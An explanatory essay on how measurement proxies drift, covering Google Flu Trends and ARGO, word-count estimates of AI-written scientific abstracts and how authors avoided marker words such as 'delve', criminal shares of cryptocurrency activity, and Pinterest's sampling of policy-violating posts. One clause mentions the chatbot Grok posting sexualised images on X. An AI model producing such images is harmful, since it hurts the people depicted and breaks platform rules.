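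### Too many searches, too few winters

With 50 million candidate searches, some will fit well by chance. If a search unrelated to flu has a one in 100,000 chance of fitting as well as a flu-related one, about 500 unrelated searches will fit that well. The final fit used 1,152 data points, which covered the same 128 weeks in each of nine regions. Flu tends to rise and fall at similar times of year in all nine, so the data contained much less information than 1,152 independent observations would.

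Testing the model on the 2007–08 season couldn't reveal this problem, because anything that returns every winter would also have passed. The fit also left out the summers, for which the CDC provided no figures. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) later showed how much difference off-season data can make. The researchers used Google Correlate, a public tool that listed the searches most correlated with a given series. When they entered CDC data up to March 2009, the list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", but when they extended the data to May 2010, which added the swine flu outbreak, most of the listed searches were about flu.

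This explains the 2009 failure better than the later one. A model that partly detects winter will miss flu in May, but it is not obvious why it would overestimate flu for two years.

### News coverage

Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates. Google had found that most rises in searches caused by news lasted three to seven days, so it used spike detectors to remove sudden rises. Copeland and colleagues concluded that news coverage had kept flu searches high for the whole 2012–13 season, and that the detectors weren't designed for this.

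Lazer and colleagues were sceptical because they thought bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had probably received at least as much coverage, and because the proportional errors were already large in 2011–12. The first point seems weaker because Google built its 2009 model partly on data from the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu, so it was less likely to select searches that news had inflated in those periods.

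Copeland and colleagues also report that refitting the old model to data from 2003 to 2012 would have lowered its estimate for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%. That would have removed about two-fifths of the error, the part that came from using an outdated model. Google had not updated the model because it had performed well in previous years. The rest of the error probably had more to do with that particular winter, and news coverage is a plausible explanation for much of it.

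### Changes to the search page

Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011, two months before the long run of overestimates began, it announced that it was suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Suppose 1,000 people search for flu and 200 of them click on a suggested search for treatments. If both searches are in the model, Google counts 1,200 flu searches, although no more people are sick.

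Lazer and colleagues blame such changes for at least part of the error. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with Google's errors, as this explanation would predict. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the model's full list of searches, so outsiders couldn't check whether it included these.

Google had a reason for keeping the model's list of searches secret. When Flu Trends launched in 2008, the New York Times printed one of them, and traffic on that search increased immediately. The readers were presumably curious rather than ill, but their searches still counted towards the estimate.

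Lazer's group uses "blue team" for changes that a system's operator makes to the process that produces the data, such as Google's search suggestions. "Red team" changes happen when the people being observed manipulate the data for their own purposes. For example, a political campaign might make its candidate trend on Twitter because journalists watch what trends there. The group found no sign of red team activity in Google Flu Trends.

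Blue team changes cause drift, since Google's engineers made them to improve the search engine and not to alter a flu estimate. Red team changes are a form of adaptation. The 2009 changes in how people searched fit neither category, because users were responding to a different disease and not trying to influence the figures. An operator can at least record its own changes and recalibrate after them, but doing so one change at a time would have been hard at Google, whose search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012.

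### Refitting on late figures

Google first tried to reduce the effect of news spikes and adopted a different fitting method. The following winter, its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and about 30% too high at the peak. *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) then announced a model that used new CDC figures throughout the season. Earlier versions had used them only in training. Less than a year later, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would stop running the public site and supply search data to research institutions instead.

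Yang and colleagues developed one of the best-known models of this kind, ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data":

yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼ·yₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢ·Xᵢ,ₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the logit of the CDC's percentage in week t, and Xᵢ,ₜ is the logarithm of the frequency of search i. The first sum covers the previous 52 weeks of CDC figures, and the second covers 100 searches. ARGO re-estimates all the coefficients every week from the most recent 104 weeks of data. Since there are more coefficients than weeks, it penalizes large coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero and leaves an average of 14 of the 100 searches in the model.

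Google's original model added the volumes of its search terms together and gave the total one coefficient. ARGO gives each term its own coefficient, so a term that stops tracking flu can lose weight while the others keep theirs. ARGO also uses recent CDC figures, which keep the estimate near the last known level.

Yang and colleagues compared each model's typical error with the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure. In the table, a value of 1 means that a model did no better than repeating that figure. The last model uses only the CDC figures from the previous three weeks.

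| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Past CDC figures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 0.608 | 2.216 | 0.957 |
| 2009 swine flu outbreak | 0.640 | 0.773 | 0.813 |
| 2010–11 | 0.596 | 1.110 | 0.794 |
| 2011–12 | 0.807 | 3.023 | 1.051 |
| 2012–13 | 0.687 | 4.451 | 1.191 |
| 2013–14 | 0.306 | 0.986 | 0.969 |
| 2014–15 | 0.438 | 0.700 | 0.928 |

Over the whole period, Google's typical error was about 0.77 percentage points and ARGO's was 0.21. In 2012–13 the errors were 2.2 and 0.34 points. The 2009 row makes Google look more accurate than it was, because the spring figures come from its later model, which Google had fitted to the same outbreak. ARGO also had an advantage because Yang and colleagues designed it after Google's failures were known, although each weekly estimate used only earlier data and that week's searches.

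ARGO still makes mistakes when something new happens. Its estimate was too low at the start of the swine flu outbreak, because past CDC figures gave no reason to expect flu in late April. The following week, it gave less weight to the past figures and more to the searches. In 2012–13 it placed the peak one week late, while Google Flu Trends placed it about four weeks late.

Late official figures can make Google's original estimates much more accurate. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, combined Google's estimates with CDC figures from the preceding three weeks and reduced the mean squared error for 2012–13 by 89%. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding Google's estimates to a model based on past flu levels reduced the model's average error by between 16.0% and 52.7%. The searches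 therefore contained useful information, even though the estimates Google made from them were often wrong.

The CDC's first release of the official figures is incomplete because some clinics report late, and the final figures take at least two or three weeks. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with the unrevised figures and got nearly the same accuracy. Refitting therefore seems to work despite some error in the reference figures, but if worried people start seeing doctors for milder illness, the refitted model will track that as well.

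Google's search data has also kept changing. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, list changes to Google Trends' geographical assignment and data collection in 2011, 2016 and 2022. In their data, the number of zeros, which Google reports when a search is too rare to disclose, rose by 40% at the start of 2024. Adding the raw search data made their forecasts of flu hospitalisations worse than using no searches. After they grouped similar searches, smoothed the series and removed long-term trends, the searches improved national accuracy by 58%. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) reports flu estimates that match or beat those of models based on past flu levels, using only searches from Google's more detailed logs as input, though the model still needs past flu figures for training.

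Copeland and colleagues explain that Google could launch Flu Trends only where official flu data existed, because it needed the data to fit the model. That ruled out the countries without official tracking, where Stefansen had suggested it could be especially helpful. ARGO needs official data every week. Without the CDC's figures, the estimate of 10.56% in January 2013 would have looked like a severe epidemic, and there would have been no data to correct it.

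## AI-written scientific abstracts: word counts that changed once they were publicised

Google kept most of the search terms in its flu model secret, so few people could have changed their searches in response to it. Researchers who estimate how much scientific writing involves AI have published the words they count, so the scientists they are measuring can read them.

Using AI to write is not in itself misuse. Many scientists use ChatGPT and similar systems to correct grammar or translate drafts, which especially helps those whose first language isn't English. Scientific abstracts are a useful comparison because researchers can estimate the share written with AI without judging any single document, and because authors who want to hide AI help can learn which words suggest it and remove them.

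### Counting excess words

One method borrows from the study of excess deaths, which compares the deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the idea to 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) For each word, they calculated p, the fraction of a year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They then projected a fraction for 2024 from 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022:

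expected p(2024) = p(2022) + 2·max[p(2022) − p(2021), 0]

Kobak and colleagues assume that a word that was becoming more common would have kept rising at the same rate, and that a word that was becoming rarer would have stayed at its 2022 level. If a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 10.5% in 2022, the projection for 2024 is 11.5%. If it actually appears in 16.7%, the excess is 5.2 percentage points, which is the excess they found for "potential". They conclude that AI processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share could be higher because some AI-processed abstracts don't contain "potential", and others would have contained it anyway.

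The floor depends on AI having caused the excess. In 2021, 190 words were unusually common, but nearly all of them concerned the content of the research, mostly Covid-19. In 2024 there were 454, and 379 of them were style words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. The researchers sorted the words into content and style without seeing when each word had surged. It is hard to think of anything except AI that would have made hundreds of style words more common so suddenly.

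A single word gives a low floor, so the researchers also counted abstracts with at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4. Their main floor for 2024 is the average, 13.5% of abstracts, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The two sets share no words, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd words. But both counts would miss abstracts whose authors edited out the AI's style.

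The lower bound on the share of abstracts involving AI was about 20% in computational fields and in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and about 5% in papers from the United Kingdom and Australia. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, and 41% for computational papers from China. These differences may not reflect how much people use AI, because, as Kobak and colleagues point out, native English speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. They suggest that the true overall share may be closer to the highest lower bounds, above 30%, but this assumes that authors in groups with lower figures use AI about as much and hide it better.

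### Fitting a mixture of human and AI text

A different method tries to estimate the share itself. Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed it in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) for peer reviews at AI conferences, and estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The papers came from 15 *Nature* journals and from arXiv and bioRxiv, two sites where scientists post papers before journals publish them.

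The method treats the whole collection as a mixture:

observed text = (1 − α)·human text + α·AI text

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 4% of the sentences in the collection, the AI share, α, is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 25%. Liang and colleagues estimated α from the full vocabulary at once by choosing the value that made the observed sentences most probable.

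The word frequencies for human writing came from papers written in 2020. To get the AI frequencies, the researchers had a model summarise human paragraphs as outlines and then write new paragraphs from those outlines. They tested the method on mixtures of 2022 text with known AI shares of 0% to 25%, and the estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. But the AI text came from the researchers' own prompts, so the test couldn't show whether the AI text that real authors use looks the same.

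| Abstracts | Estimate for November 2022 | Estimate for September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| *Nature* journals | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% |

Almost all of the November 2022 figures must be false positives, since ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. An error of a few percentage points would make little difference to the computer science estimate but could account for much of the mathematics estimate.

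These percentages are shares of sentences, while Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts. If AI had rewritten half the sentences in each abstract it touched, 22.5% of sentences would correspond to 45% of abstracts. The mixture method also detects little light editing. When Liang and colleagues had an AI proofread human abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point.

### The fall of "delve"

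In March and April 2024, several research groups published lists of words that ChatGPT overused. Liang's group, for example, listed "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted such words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. The frequency of the well-known ones, including "delve", rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, then began to fall in April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also uses often, kept becoming more common, while "is" and "are", which it tends to use less, kept declining.

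Geng and Trotta think that authors were still using AI but had begun to avoid words that might give them away. "Significant" is too ordinary to make anyone suspect an author of using AI. It had also received less publicity, since the paper that listed it had 11 citations when Geng and Trotta counted, while the two that listed "intricate" had 87 and 58. However, the publicised words were also much rarer than "significant", which weakens the comparison because rare words are easier to notice and replace.

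One sentence in a prompt can make a model use these words less often. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became less frequent but didn't disappear.

The two versions of Kobak and colleagues' work show something similar in biomedicine. The earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), used abstracts up to the end of June 2024 and reported a floor of about 11%. Adding the second half of the year raised the floor to 13.5%. The excess for "potential" rose from 4.5 to 5.2 points, and "underscores" went from 10.9 to 13.8 times its expected frequency. "Delves" stayed at 28.0 times, so it had apparently stopped rising while AI use continued to spread. It may have levelled off in biomedicine instead of falling because journals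 take months to publish a paper, so many abstracts from late 2024 would have been written before the warnings.

### Newer models as a rival explanation

Newer models may use "delve" less, which could explain the fall without any change in authors' behaviour. Another research group had attributed the fall to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall had already begun in April, and that a new model would take time to affect published abstracts. This is a good argument against GPT-4o as the original cause, but it doesn't rule out other models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was released in March.

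Later evidence strengthens the rival explanation. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite the same abstracts, and found that the newer ones no longer used "delve" and "intricate". Other words also changed in ways that are hard to explain by authors avoiding publicised words. "Furthermore" rose sharply in arXiv abstracts and then returned almost to its earlier trend, although it wasn't on the early lists that Geng and Trotta cite. Most of the models tested tend to use the word, but OpenAI's GPT-5 nano doesn't.

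Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, checked whether style words often go in and out of fashion like this. They examined the 100 words whose frequency had changed most in computer science abstracts in each of nine three-year windows. Far more style words rose and then fell in the window from 2022 to 2025 than in any earlier one, so this was not an ordinary change of fashion. The researchers say they can't tell whether authors or newer models caused it.

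Authors avoiding the publicised words and newer models using them less probably both contributed to the fall. Some authors certainly adapted, since Liang and colleagues cite research in which peer reviewers took "delve" as a sign that an author wasn't a native English speaker, and writers tried to remove such words in anticipation. Adaptation also fits the timing of the first fall better. By 2025, though, an author could have avoided "delve" just by using a current model. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that marker words, which indicate AI writing, declined again in engineering abstracts during 2025, and either explanation would fit. AI companies may also have read the published lists of these words and trained their models to avoid them, in which case publicity would have caused the fall even if no author had changed a habit.

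The cause of the change matters less for estimating the AI share than its effect on the estimate. Suppose the word that appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences falls to 5% of AI sentences, while the AI share doubles from 25% to 50%. The word now appears in 3.5% of all sentences, down from 4%. A mixture model that still uses the old 10% would estimate the AI share at 19%, down from 25%, even though the true share had doubled. The excess over the human rate would shrink from 2 points to 1.5, which is still a correct lower bound on the AI share but even less informative than before.

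Publicity might even increase the use of AI. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for some users in a theoretical model of writers who face a penalty if a detector flags their text. An author might avoid AI because its style is clumsy, but also use some of the suspicious words in their own prose. Once readers begin to look for those words, the author has to edit them out whether or not they use AI. The AI's clumsy style is then less of a drawback, and the author may switch to AI for its other advantages.

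### Estimates for 2025

When marker words become less frequent, researchers can choose new ones. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) selected marker words separately for each year, and estimated that AI had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. Authors who can avoid a few notorious words are unlikely to keep track of hundreds, many as ordinary as "within".

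Two of the researchers behind the original excess-word study have also changed the calculation. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use this formula:

AI share ≥ (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The original method gives the difference, 17%, as the minimum share of abstracts that AI processed. But AI can only add "these" to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, which are 67% of the total. Even if AI added the word to every such abstract it processed, it must have processed at least 17/67, or 25%, of all abstracts.

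Holzwarth and colleagues then tried sets of marker words of different sizes and kept the one with the highest floor, after excluding those with large statistical errors. The best sets were usually so broad that nearly every paper contained at least one of the words. In that case, they argue, almost every AI-processed paper would contain one too, so the floor should be close to the true share, and they treat it as an estimate. The results are much higher than before:

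| Source | Texts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2025 | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% |

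The first two rows cover the same year. Holzwarth and colleagues say the figures differ because the old method underestimates, but it may be partly because the new study covers only open-access papers with a standard set of sections. The figure for full papers is higher because AI help anywhere in a paper counts.

The new estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what human authors would have written without using AI. In the comparison of countries, 83% of full papers contained at least one of a fixed set of words in 2022, and 95% did in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate an AI share of 68% from these figures and the earlier trend. If human authors alone would have reached 88% by 2025, perhaps because they had picked up the style from reading AI text, the formula would give 7/12, or 58%. The researchers recovered the true share to within two percentage points on simulated papers,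 but they gave the method the correct human word frequencies, so the test couldn't check that assumption. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes its lower bound more cautiously, as the share of abstracts whose wording departs from the earlier trend.

Surveys provide a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing. That makes a majority plausible, although the respondents weren't a sample of biomedical authors and weren't asked about a particular paper.

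Mixture estimates have a different weakness, because they depend on which AI text the researchers use for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one estimating an AI share of 35% and the other 18%. In a 2026 study, Geng and colleagues try to reduce this problem by fitting a mixture of human text and text from several models, each with two prompts. They find that the share of text resembling GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, rises and then falls as text resembling other models takes its place. If GPT-3.5 text were the only AI text used for comparison, that change could look like a decline in AI writing.

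## Criminal use of cryptocurrency: one public ledger, very different shares

Estimates of the criminal share of cryptocurrency use range from under 1% to nearly half, even though the researchers can all download the same complete data. This gap is far wider than the one between two studies of AI writing in computer science abstracts, whose estimates differed by a factor of two.

Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, has a public ledger called the blockchain that lists every payment since January 2009, with the time, the amount and the sending and receiving addresses. An address works like an account number with no name attached, and anyone can create as many as they like. The ledger gives an exact total but doesn't show what a payment was for, so researchers have to learn from other sources which addresses belong to criminals.

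### Starting from known darknet users

Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, analysed the ledger up to April 2017. They first grouped addresses into users. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, the same person must control both, and if another payment draws on B and C, all three belong to one user. This method produced about 106 million users, which is probably too many, because someone who has two addresses but never combines them in a payment counts as two users.

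They then looked for users with known links to illegal trade. Police had seized bitcoins from 1,016 of them. About six million had exchanged money with one of 17 darknet markets, which are hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods. Another 448 had posted their addresses on darknet forums.

This sample missed anyone who used only unidentified markets, so the researchers extended it in two ways. The first used trading networks. A program put the known users in an illegal community and everyone else in a legal one. It then moved any user who traded with their own community less than that community's share of all transactions would predict, and repeated this until nobody moved. The known users took part in 32% of transactions, so at the start a user who made 35% of their trades with them would move to the illegal community, even though the other 65% were with the legal one.

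The second method used behavioural traits, in a model with two conditions:

user is illegal if β₁·x₁ + ε₁ > 0

illegal user is detected if β₂·x₂ + ε₂ > 0

Here x₁ contains traits that might indicate illegal use, such as efforts to hide where coins came from, or trading at times when many darknet markets were open. The traits in x₂ affect the chance of detection. For example, people who used Bitcoin before the FBI closed the Silk Road market in October 2013 had more opportunities to get caught. With only the first condition, the model could not separate the traits of criminals from the traits of criminals who get caught.

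| Share of | Known users only | Estimate for all illegal users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5.9% | 26% |
| Transactions | 32% | 46% |
| Dollar value | 13% | 23% |

The last column averages the two methods' estimates of 45.7% and 46.7% of transactions. Foley and colleagues take the agreement as a sign of robustness, but both methods started from the same known users and the same version of the ledger, so an error in that shared data would affect both results. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) warns that one wrongly labelled starting address inflates an estimate. In a network method, the error can also spread to that address's trading partners.

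### Removing transfers that are not payments

Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of Bitcoin volume at the end of 2020. They first removed transfers in which no money changes hands, which they calculate make up 90% of the raw volume. For example, someone who holds a single parcel of 10 bitcoins and wants to pay 8 has to send all 10 and receive 2 back as change. Many users also pass coins through long chains of their own temporary addresses, sometimes to hide where the coins came from.

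About 80% of the remaining volume involved exchanges, where people buy and sell bitcoins, or similar trading firms. Foley and colleagues removed exchanges from their data to measure purchases of goods and services. Makarov and Schoar give this as one reason for the gap between the studies. The other is that the network method can mistake temporary addresses for real illegal users and count the same money several times.

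Makarov and Schoar don't mention that their 3% is a share of value, while Foley and colleagues' 46% is a share of transactions. Foley and colleagues' share of value was 23%, so comparing value with value halves the higher figure. Exchange volume may explain most of the remaining difference. If Foley and colleagues' data represent the 20% of volume that doesn't involve exchanges, then 23% of that is 4.6% of the total, and the 13% from known illegal users alone is 2.6%. This calculation is rough because the studies cover different years, and Foley and colleagues count everything an illegal user did, while Makarov and Schoar count money arriving at illegal services. Still, the studies seem to disagree more about which total volume to use as the denominator than about the amount of crime.

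Leaving out exchanges makes sense for estimating how many purchases are illegal, but not for estimating how much of the money on the ledger is illegal. Makarov and Schoar's figure is also incomplete. They couldn't identify the recipients of about 20% of volume, which came from exchanges and trading firms, and some of those recipients may have been criminals.

### An invented ledger

Suppose $1,000 million moves across a ledger in a month. People send $800 million of it to themselves and $150 million to or from exchanges. The other $50 million pays for goods and services. Of that, $4 million goes to addresses labelled as criminal, $16 million to addresses labelled as lawful, and $30 million to unlabelled addresses.

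The criminal total is $4 million if every unlabelled address is lawful. If the criminal share is the same for unlabelled addresses as for labelled ones, 20% of the unlabelled $30 million is criminal too, and the total is $10 million. If all the unlabelled money is criminal, the total reaches its maximum of $34 million.

| Denominator | Unlabelled all lawful | Unlabelled like labelled | Unlabelled all criminal |
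|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the ledger, $1,000m | 0.4% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Transfers between different people, $200m | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Payments for goods and services, $50m | 8% | 20% | 68% |

Changing only the denominator multiplies the share by 20. Even without the extreme assumption in the last column, the highest share is 50 times the lowest.

Researchers who drop unlabelled items can assume, without noticing, that those items resemble the labelled ones. In Elliptic++, a set of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions, 2.2% are labelled illicit, 20.6% licit and 77.1% unknown. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) shows that the illicit share is 9.8% when the unknown transactions are excluded. Excluding them is reasonable for training a program to tell the two classes apart, but the 9.8% figure is a valid estimate of crime only if the unknown transactions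 resemble the labelled ones.

### Counting only identified addresses

The best-known yearly figures come from Chainalysis, which sells tracing services to government agencies and crypto companies. Agencies have more reason to buy tracing if crime is widespread, while crypto companies would probably prefer a low estimate of the criminal share, so Chainalysis's commercial interests could bias its figures in either direction.

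Chainalysis covers many cryptocurrencies and adds up the money received by addresses it has identified as illicit. It treats all other addresses as lawful until it learns otherwise. It generally excludes ordinary drug dealing paid for in cryptocurrency, because those payments look like any others on the ledger. It also leaves out later laundering, to avoid counting the same money twice.

Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports the newest estimate, at least $154 billion, which is still under 1% of all transactions. Sanctioned entities received $104 billion of this, according to Asia Times. About two-thirds of the illicit total therefore depends on whom governments have chosen to sanction, and a new sanction can raise the total without any change in how people use cryptocurrency. Some of the people counted aren't criminals in any ordinary sense. Chainalysis acknowledged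 in *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* that its sanctions total included average users who happened to live in sanctioned places. The $154 billion is a floor for activity that meets the company's definition, which is broader than crime in some respects and narrower in others.

The estimated share still depends heavily on the denominator. A rival company, TRM Labs, counts $158 billion in criminal income for 2025 in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026). This is 1.2% of the transaction volume that the company can attribute to known services and wallets, but 2.7% of the money that left exchanges and similar services. TRM Labs prefers the second figure because it compares criminals' income with the money available to spend, and because rapid trading inflates that denominator less.

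Neither denominator corrects for criminal addresses that the companies miss. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) describes an academic test of Chainalysis's labels against the known addresses of three illegal services. Chainalysis had found 95% of the addresses of one darknet market, Wall Street Market, and 79% of those of another, Hansa Market, but only 25% of those of BestMixer, a service for hiding where coins came from. False positive rates were at most 0.15%. Marrinan explains that the companies label cautiously because the police need evidence that will stand up in court. No single correction would work for all these services, since the count of addresses would have to be multiplied by four for BestMixer but raised by only about 5% for Wall Street Market.

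A source of labels can also stop producing new ones. *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* (2026) draws on 23,882 valid addresses posted on HackForums, of which experts verified 2,438 as illicit. New addresses almost stopped appearing there after 2022. An estimate based on this forum alone would show Bitcoin crime nearly disappearing in 2023, even though only the posting had stopped.

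### Revisions to past years

Chainalysis often identifies an address months or years after the crime and then adds the address's past income to the years in which it arrived. Each edition therefore revises earlier totals:

| Year of activity | First estimate | Estimate a year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20.6 billion | $39.6 billion | 92% |
| 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | 90% |
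| 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | 40% |

The share for 2023 rose from 0.34% to 0.61%. Late labels account for only part of these increases. The revised figure for 2022 includes $8.7 billion in claims against FTX, an exchange that collapsed that year. Chainalysis added these claims after a jury convicted FTX's former chief executive of fraud. Without them, the 2022 figure would have risen by 50%. Chainalysis also added services in sanctioned countries to the 2022 figure, and in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) it began to include some addresses that it only suspected of illicit activity.

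The delay makes crime appear to fall. In its 2024 report, Chainalysis announced a significant drop, from $39.6 billion in 2022 to $24.2 billion in 2023, but a year later it had raised the 2023 figure to $46.1 billion. Its 2025 report then showed a fall from $46.1 billion to $40.9 billion in 2024, and it later raised the 2024 figure to $57.2 billion. Chainalysis warned both times that the newest figure would grow, but the comparisons were still misleading because the earlier year's labels had been accumulating for a year longer. Estimates of the same age rise every year, whether they are first estimates or ones made a year later.

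Analysts can correct for a typical delay in labeling, much as a nowcast fills in data that haven't arrived. Chainalysis noted that its totals had grown by an average of 25% between editions and projected that its 2024 total, first reported as $40.9 billion, would pass $51 billion. The later figure was $57.2 billion, much closer to the projection than to the original total. If the 2025 total grows by 25% after publication, it will reach about $190 billion. If it grows by 90%, as the 2023 total did, it will reach about $290 billion. The correction depends on labels arriving at the usual pace, and there is little reason to expect that when most of the total comes from a few large sanctioned networks.

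Changes in the denominator also affect the estimated illicit share. TRM Labs first put the share for 2023 at 0.63% and now puts it at 2.4%. Its criminal total roughly doubled, from $34.8 billion to $73.3 billion, and the two shares imply that its denominator shrank from about $5.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion after the company decided to exclude more trading and technical transfers. Chainalysis's share fell from 0.61% for 2023 to a first estimate of 0.14% for 2024. Its criminal total fell by only 11%, but the implied denominator nearly quadrupled. Levin (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Chainalysis, called the 0.14% a lower bound.

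### Moving to other currencies

Foley and colleagues found that the illegal share of Bitcoin activity began to fall in 2016, mainly because legal use grew faster than illegal use. Between the start of 2016 and April 2017, the estimated number of illegal users rose from 21 million to 27 million, while the number of legal users rose from 21 million to 77 million. The illegal share of users therefore fell from half to about a quarter.

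Some criminals were also leaving Bitcoin. In August 2016, AlphaBay, one of the largest darknet markets, began to accept Monero, a cryptocurrency that conceals who is paying whom. Foley and colleagues compared illegal and legal Bitcoin users in the eight weeks before and after. Illegal users had been making about 217,000 Bitcoin transactions a day, and this fell by about 90,000 relative to legal users. AlphaBay's customers may have bought just as many drugs as before, but an estimate based on Bitcoin would have shown a decline. The researchers add that some illegal users may later have returned to Bitcoin.

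According to TRM Labs, Bitcoin's share of illicit cryptocurrency volume fell from 97% in 2016 to 19% in 2022. If total illicit volume had tripled over those years, from 100 units to 300, the amount on Bitcoin's ledger would still have fallen from 97 to 57, and an analyst who watched only Bitcoin would have reported a 41% drop.

Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, carried 63% of the illicit volume that Chainalysis counted for 2024 and 84% for 2025. Adaptation to surveillance probably does not explain all of this shift, since lawful users were adopting stablecoins too, and the companies that issue them can freeze criminals' funds. The 2025 figures also include A7A5, a new Russian stablecoin tied to the ruble, which accounts for $72 billion of TRM Labs' total of $158 billion.

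Chainalysis tracks stablecoins, so its total still includes transactions by criminals who switch to them from Bitcoin. The total leaves out Monero, so a darknet market that accepted only Monero would not appear in it.

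## Measuring violations inside a platform by sampling and labelling

Chainalysis starts from addresses it already knows are criminal, so its total leaves out any crime it hasn't found. A company that holds all its own traffic can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample and labelling every item in it, whether or not anyone has reported or suspected it. A proxy is worth using only if it is cheaper or faster than such a sample, or if the people who need the estimate can't draw one. Outsiders usually can't unless the content is public, as with the sexualised images the chatbot Grok posted on X.

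The image-sharing platform Pinterest has drawn samples like this every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a particular rule:

θ = Σⱼ Cⱼ·Yⱼ / Σⱼ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views post j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Pinterest knows every Cⱼ from its logs but has to estimate how many of the views were of violating posts.

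### Drawing and reweighting the sample

Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score, s. The chance of selecting a post is proportional to this weight:

wⱼ = Cⱼ·(sⱼ + ε)

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection, and posts without a score get the day's median score. A language model that can read images then labels each selected post according to the written policy. The system divides each post's contribution by its probability of selection, which corrects for selecting risky posts more often.

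Suppose posts with a score of 0.99 receive 10,000 of a day's million views, and posts with a score of 0.01 receive the other 990,000. Violations account for 800 views in the first group and 200 in the second, so the true share is 0.1% of views. Views multiplied by score come to 9,900 in both groups, so a sample of 10,000 posts drawn in proportion to that product takes about 5,000 from each. The sample then contains about 400 violations from the high-scoring group and about one from the low-scoring group.

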